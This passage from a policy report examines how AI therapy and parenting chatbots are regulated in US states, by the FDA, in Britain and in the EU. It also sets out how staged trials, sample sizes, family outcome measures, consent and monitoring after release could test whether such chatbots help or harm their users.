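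The policy must also describe tests, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. None of the trials described so far randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a human therapist. The law doesn't specify a trial, a sample size or a measure of harm, and the reviews can be internal. A supplier could therefore file a policy based largely on tests with simulated users. It could also file no policy and forgo the defense.

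The table compares the main state laws.

| State | Largest penalty or award named in the law | Does it require evidence of benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | $10,000 per violation | No, and such evidence doesn't lift the ban |
| Nevada | $15,000 per violation | Not for products, and such evidence doesn't lift the ban |
| Utah | $2,500 per violation, or $5,000 for breaking an order | Only through efficacy reviews in an optional defense |
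| California | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | No |
| New York | $15,000 per day | No |
| Vermont | Remedies under its consumer-protection law | Only through its exception for federally authorized products |

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) generally reserves mental-health services for professionals, but it allows AI services in studies that an ethics board has approved. Professionals may also prescribe or recommend software that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized. A developer can therefore test a tool in Vermont, submit the results to the FDA and, if the FDA authorizes the tool, offer it through clinicians. The Illinois and Nevada laws contain no such route.

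### Medical device or wellness product

The FDA's rules depend on a product's intended use. Under federal law, software is a medical device if its makers intend it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) explains that regulators judge intent from a company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it.

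For now, the FDA chooses not to regulate low-risk devices that fall between these two groups. One example is an app that offers a "skill of the day" to help patients with a psychiatric diagnosis cope with anxiety. In January 2026, the agency updated its guidance on low-risk wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions, as Boubker (2026) describes in *Digital Health Policy*.

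The parenting chatbot is probably a wellness product. If its maker claimed that it treated attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the same software would probably become a device. One man's use of a general-purpose chatbot as a therapist doesn't make it a device, because the maker's intent is what counts. But a disclaimer doesn't necessarily prevent a chatbot from being a device. If a company built a "depression program" into the chatbot and promoted it to patients, the design and marketing could outweigh the disclaimer.

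The FDA requires a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the devices it regulates. Mental-health trials for the agency typically compare the device with a sham or another active program. The comparison program should match the device in everything except the therapy itself, including how much time people spend with it. This is a much stricter test than comparing the device with a waitlist.

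The FDA also has a partial answer to companies repeatedly replacing their models. A developer can submit a plan of future changes and, once the agency authorizes it, make those changes without a new application each time. For generative AI, the agency would look at the limits on automatic updates and how the company would track performance afterwards. Replacing the whole model might be too large a change for such a plan.

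When the FDA published this paper in November 2025, it had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none for mental health. It had also authorized fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices that didn't use AI. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a status page on a wellness app's website, Moen (2026) found no generative-AI product for a mental-health condition among the 1,614 devices on the agency's list in late September.

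However, a language model that interacts with patients can get clearance. In June, the company UpDoc announced clearance for a tool that adjusts patients' medication doses within limits their clinician sets. Manatt Health describes this as the first clearance of software in which patients interact with a language model, although the tool does not provide therapy.

### What the FDA's advisers said

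On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to judge therapy devices that use generative AI. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting was not about broadly available AI tools (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025), so the discussion left out the chatbots that most people use.

An FDA advisory committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that members saw probable benefits, including earlier treatment and better access in rural areas, but worried that the chatbot would invent information or miss signs that a human therapist would notice. They wanted a clinician to examine each patient first and agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse.

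Members thought waitlists might not be ideal comparison groups. They wanted trials to enroll people like those who would actually use the device, and they wanted the analysis to count missed cases and adverse events. The FDA then asked about versions people could get without a prescription, including one that would diagnose and treat depression on its own. Members agreed that independent investigators should run high-quality trials over a substantial period. They were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression.

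The committee was most concerned about a version for children. Law360 reports that its 11 members at first sat in silence and Bhatt then said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." The members later acknowledged that such a tool might help children who couldn't see a therapist, for example because of stigma or a parent's resistance. But they wanted large, well-controlled trials run by specialists, and separate designs for different ages.

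The committee only advises the FDA, so none of this binds developers. The main public follow-up was a discussion paper on all medical devices that use generative AI, which the FDA (2026) issued on August 18, 2026, inviting comments on risk, evidence and monitoring. The paper would sort devices by how independently they act and how much damage a wrong answer could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The committee had wanted a similar scale. A chatbot that diagnosed and treated severe depression without a clinician would rank high on both measures, while one that reminded patients to practice a breathing exercise would rank low.

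The FDA received hundreds of comments on its discussion paper, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). A discussion paper creates no new duties, so developers still have no FDA standard written specifically for AI therapy.

Congress has not filled the gap either. A House discussion draft from June would have blocked state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on how people use them, for three years, so most of the chatbot laws would probably have remained in force. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. Manatt Health reports that by the summer the department had acted only against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems.

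### Britain and the European Union

British and EU device rules also depend on the maker's stated purpose. Under February 2025 guidance from Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, digital mental-health software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose, such as treating depression, and does more than present simple content like a digital workbook. A therapy chatbot would normally meet both conditions, but the parenting chatbot would not meet the first.

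The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence for medical devices and usually requires an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The EU's AI Act also applies to products with no medical purpose. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2, 2026, it has required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

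An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover areas such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The rules now take effect on December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The requirement for clinical evidence comes from the medical device regulation, so a general-purpose chatbot or a parenting tool can enter the European market without evidence that it helps anyone.

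### What psychologists advise

The American Psychological Association issued a health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps in November 2025. It warned people not to rely on them for psychological treatment and called for randomized trials and long-term studies. It also asked for special protections for children and teenagers. The association's page *Discussing AI use in therapy* covers how clinicians can talk with patients about the chatbots they already use for emotional support.

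This guidance is more practical for the depressed man than a rule about intended use. If he has a therapist, she can ask what the chatbot tells him and whether he has stopped seeing friends. But the advisory doesn't bind the companies that make chatbots, and the guidance for clinicians can't help people who never see a clinician.

### Do strict rules protect people or cut off help?

Supporters of the bans say that vulnerable people need trained professionals who answer to a licensing board. Mario Treto, who heads the Illinois licensing agency, said that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals" (quoted in Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*). Berbeco, a sponsor of Vermont's law, says that AI tools "are not healthcare" in VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care?* (2026).

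Some supporters of these laws also have jobs to protect. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers says it led the campaign for the state's law and calls unregulated AI a danger both to the public and to the integrity of licensed professionals. The Illinois agency's announcement, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), mentions protecting therapists' jobs as well as patients. Licensed therapists gain when a law removes a cheaper competitor, though their safety concerns may still be valid.

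Opponents argue that the bans could leave people without any help. The Reason Foundation, which generally favors free markets, says in *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the law could deny residents "a new form of safe and effective treatment". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and AI developers among other businesses, makes a milder argument about the FDA's rules. It supports the goal of safe and effective devices but warns that poorly judged requirements could delay patients' access to useful ones.

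Both sides rely on unproven assumptions. Calling the tools "safe and effective" goes beyond what the trials found. The case for a ban is strongest if people who lose a therapy app see a professional instead, but many can't afford one, and some will turn to a general-purpose chatbot, which the bans barely restrict and which may have fewer safeguards for a crisis.

A ban that covers only purpose-built tools is therefore hard to defend as a safety measure. It may usefully stop misleading claims, but it could also push people toward products that nobody designed for therapy. Researchers could check this by comparing Illinois with similar states to see whether people in Illinois began to see therapists more often, used ChatGPT more, or went without help.

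## What would an adequate real-world test look like?

An adequate test would follow real users for months, compare them with people who do what they would have done without the tool, and continue after the tool's release. No single study can do all of this, so several research groups propose testing in stages and giving a tool to more people only after it passes each stage.

| Stage | What it can detect | What should stop it |
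|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests | Dangerous replies, missed crises, worse replies to some kinds of user | A score below a pass mark set in advance, overall or for any group |
| Supervised pilot | Common faults with real people, and slow responses to alerts | A serious harm the tool may have caused, an alert that staff missed, or too few people using the tool |
| Randomized trial | Average benefit, and harms that affect a few people in a hundred | Clearly more people getting worse with the tool than without it |
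| Limited release | Problems in ordinary use, without payment or close supervision | Much worse results than in the trial, or more crises than staff can handle |
| Continued monitoring | Rare harms, and damage from updates | More reports of harm than a limit set in advance |

Surgeons introduce new operations in stages, and *From scanner to scalpel* adapts their system to medical AI. The article is about radiology and brain surgery, but one of its points applies equally to chatbots. Even if an algorithm has learned from millions of past records, there may be no evidence of how it performs in live use, so a large test on old data can't replace a test with patients.

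*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) proposes a similar path for software that interviews new psychiatric patients. A hospital would first compare tools on written cases, then try one under clinical supervision. The software would need a large clinical trial before it could work alone. For therapy chatbots, Bunge and Desage propose tests that start with simulated clients and end with large numbers of real users. Judges would rate conversations without knowing whether they involved a chatbot or a therapist, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, Golden and Aboujaoude's comparison of seven published approaches.

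One of the seven is a checklist, *Readiness Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence-Mental Health Deployment and Implementation (READI)*, by Stade, Eichstaedt and colleagues. It covers safety, privacy, equity, effectiveness, engagement and how well a tool fits into existing services. These are sensible headings, but the checklist produces no score, so a company would still have to decide for itself what counts as a failure.

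### Before people rely on the tool

Scenario tests need a pass mark for each kind of user as well as an overall one, because an average can hide poor results for some users. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) ran 500 simulated conversations with a tool that helps people with depression choose an antidepressant. The tool's first guess at what the patient meant was right 81.9% of the time when the simulated patient was at ease with medical language, but 47.6% of the time when the patient had limited health literacy.

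Teams should also decide what counts as passing before they see any results, because people who have spent a year on a chatbot will be tempted to accept whatever score it gets. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* describes one method. Experts review replies to relevant and off-topic prompts against minimum standards, and the team records its decision and repeats the process after each revision. The paper's example is a text-messaging program for people quitting smoking, but a tool that suicidal people may use would need much stricter standards.

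A tool that passes is ready for a pilot, where staff can step in. Graupensperger and colleagues tested Spring Health's chatbot on three groups in turn and improved it between groups. This is a good use of a pilot. But only 184 of the 3,406 people they screened were eligible, and participants could earn up to $275, including $50 for each week in which they used the chatbot for an hour. About 95% stayed to the end, and the researchers rightly warn that this doesn't show how many people would use the app without payment.

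A pilot is also too small to rule out serious harm. By the rule of three, if none of 125 people came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4%.

Sometimes a pilot's most useful result is that people don't want the tool. *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews* discusses why participants didn't keep to the program in a randomized study of a chatbot for depressed young people on psychiatric waiting lists. The researchers ended the study early and had no outcome data to analyze. The participants had an obvious need and little other help, so developers can't assume that a shortage of care will make people use a chatbot.

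### A realistic alternative

The comparison group in a trial should do what people would do if the tool didn't exist. For a parenting chatbot, that might mean searching the web, asking a sister or using ChatGPT. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities* (Birk, Kochhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment whose comparison group got a library of popular online content, like the content people find when they look for help. This group's results were almost the same as those of people using purpose-built digital programs, with an effect size below 0.15. A company that compares its app with a waitlist could therefore report a benefit that its customers could get from free videos.

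If the tool is meant to work without a clinician, the trial could include a third group who use it with a clinician involved. The FDA's advisers thought it might be important to show that a chatbot alone does as well as one with human involvement. Therabot's trial had no such comparison.

Researchers should publish their plan before enrolling anyone, so that they can't choose the most favorable outcome afterwards. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* calls for this in every evaluation of AI that patients use. Reporting guidelines for AI trials already exist, including SPIRIT-AI for plans and CONSORT-AI for results. Birk and colleagues recommend them because a phrase like "we tested ChatGPT" leaves out the model version, the instructions and the safety filters, any of which could change the result.

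An independent committee should review the results during the trial and stop it if the tool is clearly making people worse. These early reviews need a stricter threshold than the final analysis, because each extra review makes it more likely that an alarming difference will appear by chance.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 7% of people get clearly worse over a few weeks without the tool, which is close to what Luettgau and colleagues found, and that the tool raises this to 9%. Among a million users, that would mean 20,000 more people getting worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

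n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.07 and p₂ is 0.09. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. This gives 7.84 × 0.147 ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,900 people in each group.

A family trial needs more people because relatives' outcomes tend to move together. If a father has a bad month, his daughter probably does too, so measuring both provides less information than measuring two strangers. With m people per family and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the number of people must increase by a factor of

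1 + (m − 1)ρ

With three people per family and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6. Each group then needs about 4,600 people, or about 1,540 families. To allow for a fifth of the families dropping out, researchers should recruit about 1,925 families for each group.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a pilot could help check it. The trial would need about 1,150 families per group if the correlation were 0.1, and about 1,920 if it were 0.5. These numbers apply only to harm averaged over all three family members. To detect the same rise among children alone, with one child from each family, researchers would need about 2,900 families per group.

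Luettgau and colleagues divided 2,302 participants equally among nine groups, only one of which was the comparison group that discussed hobbies. That left 256 people to compare with 2,046. With those numbers, the smallest rise in deterioration that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting was from 7% to between 12% and 13%. It had at most about a one in five chance of detecting a rise to 9%. So its finding of similar rates in every group rules out a very large harm from personal advice but not a moderate one.

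If the same 2,302 people had been split into two equal groups, the study could have detected a rise to a little over 10%. Luettgau and colleagues used nine groups because they also wanted to compare different instructions for the chatbot. They did not formally calculate the sample size.

A trial with thousands of families is still far too small to detect the rarest harms. If the ordinary suicide rate is 9 per 100,000 people a year, a study would have to follow about 260,000 people in each group for a year to detect a doubling. No developer will run such a trial for a chatbot, so evidence on suicide will have to come from monitoring after release and from more common warning signs, such as suicidal thoughts.

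### What to measure in a family

A family trial should assess everyone the advice affects, starting with a separate well-being score for each person. Suppose Leah's father uses a parenting chatbot for three months. His distress falls by three points, while Leah's rises by three. Their average distress hasn't changed, and researchers who surveyed only him would record a success. The published trial plan should limit how much worse any group, such as the children, may do. If a group exceeds that limit, the tool should fail the trial, however much the others gain.

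Researchers should also measure conflict, but counting arguments isn't enough. Fewer arguments may mean that the family gets on better, that Leah has stopped talking to her father, or that somebody is afraid. In a violent family, a woman who argues less may be in more danger. Interviewers could ask each person in private how recent disagreements ended and whether they feel safe at home.

Whether children confide in other people is just as important and easy to miss. Golden and Aboujaoude cite a nationally representative survey from late 2025 in which 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice, most without telling anyone. A trial could ask children whether they have told any person about their most serious worry. If they confide more in the chatbot and less in people, the adults who could help may never find out about the worry.

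Counting visits to doctors and counselors and calls to helplines would show whether the tool leads people to human help or replaces it. Fewer visits could be a good sign, but only if symptoms have also improved.

Finally, researchers should interview people who never used the tool. Leah's mother may have noticed that her husband now pauses before he shouts, or that he quotes the chatbot to win arguments. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that few studies have examined how AI affects relationships, and argues that questions about loneliness can miss slow damage to them. For example, someone who is losing the habit of talking to their brother may not feel lonely.

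### Consent, rescue and privacy

Each adult in the family should decide separately whether to join the trial, and a child should be able to refuse even if both parents agree. Researchers should ask the child alone, in words suited to the child's age, and ask again during a long trial. A seven-year-old can understand "a computer will give Dad ideas about bedtime", but a 15-year-old should also know what the company stores and who could read it.

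Before asking any questions, researchers must tell the child what they would have to report and to whom. If Joe tells an interviewer that his stepfather hits him, the team needs a plan that doesn't begin with calling his stepfather. Requiring a parent's permission may also keep children like Joe out of the trial. Ethics boards in the United States can sometimes waive parental permission when it wouldn't protect the child, if researchers protect the child in another way.

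Every participant needs a way to get urgent help. The FDA's advisers suggested a one-tap button that connects the user to more support. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) set out to build a procedure in which software and clinicians together screen a chatbot's users for suicide risk and respond to it. Birk and colleagues warn that human oversight can offer only reassurance, and want researchers to specify who is responsible, what that person can see, when they act and what they can change.

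Rescuing participants in crisis can also distort a trial's results. If staff read the chatbot group's conversations, they will discover crises they would miss in the comparison group, and the chatbot may look more dangerous than it is. If staff help those people, the chatbot's final results may look better than they should. Both groups should therefore answer the same safety questions on the same dates, and the trial should count each rescue as an outcome.

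A trial must also balance privacy against the need to follow up with participants. The Swiss researchers who collected no email addresses protected their students' privacy but couldn't find out what had happened to most of them. A trial could instead store contact details separately from conversations, with different staff in charge of each. It should never show one family member another's answers, and should remove messages participants paste in from people outside the study.

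### After release

A limited release shows how people use a tool when nobody pays them, but it can't by itself show that the tool helps. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 users of Slingshot AI's chatbot for up to a year. Depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks, but the study had no comparison group, so that figure includes any natural recovery. The researchers also classed 57.2% of users as not responding. People who used the chatbot more did better, but they may have kept using it because they already felt better.

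After a wider release, somebody has to collect reports of harm. None of the seven approaches that Golden and Aboujaoude compared, including their own, specifies systematic monitoring for adverse events. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that none of their 21 studies defined the term. Without a shared definition, one company might count only suicide attempts while another counts every user who feels worse, so nobody could compare their products.

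Golden and Aboujaoude propose a system like the international one for medicines, in which national centers pool reports so that rare side effects become visible. Their system would set thresholds for reviewing or withdrawing a tool. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of AI that predicts patients' outcomes, points out that existing frameworks in that field also don't define when a warning from monitoring should lead to a formal new evaluation.

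A simple rule could use the number of reports expected in a month, λ, and start a review when the count exceeds

λ + 3√λ

If a company normally gets 25 reports a month, the limit is 40, because chance alone would rarely push the count higher than that. A news story could push it over 40 by prompting people to report old cases, so passing the limit should lead to an investigation before anyone withdraws the tool.

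Routine quality checks can catch some problems before users report them. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes a 0–5 score for how well a wellness tool uses techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy. Developers can calculate it before and after an update to see whether the tool's replies have gotten worse.

### Testing a product that keeps changing

A company may replace its model several times during a trial. Freezing the product would prevent this, but *Trials of Intervention Principles* argues that it also locks in the product's defects and often produces evidence about an outdated tool. The paper instead recommends testing a principle while the software that applies it keeps improving. For family advice, the principle might be that the chatbot asks about the other person's side before it offers an opinion.

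*Designing and conducting interventional trials with passive-sensing applications on patient-owned smartphones* draws on a trial with cancer patients and recommends separating core clinical changes from minor functional ones. That works for an app with fixed content, where a new button is a minor change. In an app that uses a language model, replacing the model can change every reply even if the screen and instructions stay the same, so it should count as a core change until tests show otherwise.

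Researchers could still test a range of versions. They would state in advance which instructions and safeguards must stay the same, and admit a new model only after it passed the scenario tests. For a while after each change, they would, where possible, randomly assign new participants to the old or the new version. If both groups did better than the comparison group, the result would be more likely to hold for the next version too. The trial could miss a small difference between versions, because detecting one would take many more participants.

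*A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions* describes another approach, by Mohr and colleagues, that continuously compares several apps during the study, drops the worse ones and assigns people to those that remain. This suits a large service where results appear quickly. It is riskier when harms develop slowly, because an app that people like in the first week could stay in the study and still damage their relationships by the sixth month.

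### When nobody can be kept from using a chatbot

Researchers can't take ChatGPT away from a comparison group, and many people who promise not to use it will do so anyway. An encouragement design avoids this problem by randomly choosing who gets an invitation to use the tool, such as a free subscription and a short lesson. Everyone remains free to choose. The effect on the people who use it because of the invitation is

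effect of use = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in use

Suppose 60% of the invited group use the tool and 8.2% get worse, while 30% of the other group use it and 7.6% get worse. Dividing the difference in outcomes (0.6 percentage points) by the difference in use (0.3) gives the effect of use, two percentage points, the same rise from 7% to 9% as before. But because the groups differ so little in use, the study would need about 32,000 people in each. The calculation also assumes that the invitation affects people only by changing whether they use the tool. A lesson on stress that prompted someone to see a doctor would break that assumption.

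Researchers could also pay a random half of regular users to stop using the chatbot for a month. *Optimising for Flourishing* identifies a lack of studies comparing chatbot use with abstention, and this trial would help fill that gap. People who depend on the chatbot most might refuse, so the study could miss those most at risk.

A staggered release works better for new features. OpenAI could have switched on its notifications to parents for a random half of linked families a few months before the rest. Independent researchers could then have surveyed consenting parents and teenagers in both halves. No family would have lost a feature it already had. The comparison ends once everyone has the feature, so this method works best for effects that appear within months.

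All of these designs are easier with the company's help, but they are more credible if the company can't control the results. Outside researchers could run their analyses on the company's computers and take away only totals, so that no conversations leave the company. They would need the right to publish without the company's approval. Golden and Aboujaoude suggest that companies pay into a common fund for the bodies that evaluate these tools, without being able to direct money to particular evaluations or block publication.

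### The cost of waiting

Testing takes time, and people suffer in the meantime. Glasner and colleagues put the number of suicides at 720,000 to 800,000 a year worldwide. If a chatbot could prevent even a small share of them, each year of delay would lead to many avoidable deaths. Birk and colleagues describe the opposite danger, which David Collingridge identified decades ago. By the time evidence about a new technology arrives, people may depend on it too much for anyone to change it easily.

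The argument that delay does harm assumes that the tool helps. Withholding a tool from a million people for a year leaves 20,000 worse off if it would have kept two in every hundred from getting worse, but releasing it harms just as many if it makes two in every hundred worse. The trials so far suggest that purpose-built tools have a small average benefit, so waiting for perfect evidence could well do more harm than good for people with mild symptoms and no other help. Skipping trials is much harder to justify for children and people with psychosis, because they have rarely taken part in any.

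The amount of testing should therefore depend on the risk. Golden and Aboujaoude propose basic requirements for every mental-health chatbot, such as crisis referral and honest marketing, and stricter evidence for tools that do more. A bedtime adviser might need only scenario tests, a pilot and monitoring, while a chatbot that treats depressed teenagers should go through every stage. When a company can't serve everyone at once, it can choose the first users at random and compare them with those still waiting, without adding any delay. Millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots for support, so testing those chatbots now wouldn't keep help from anyone.
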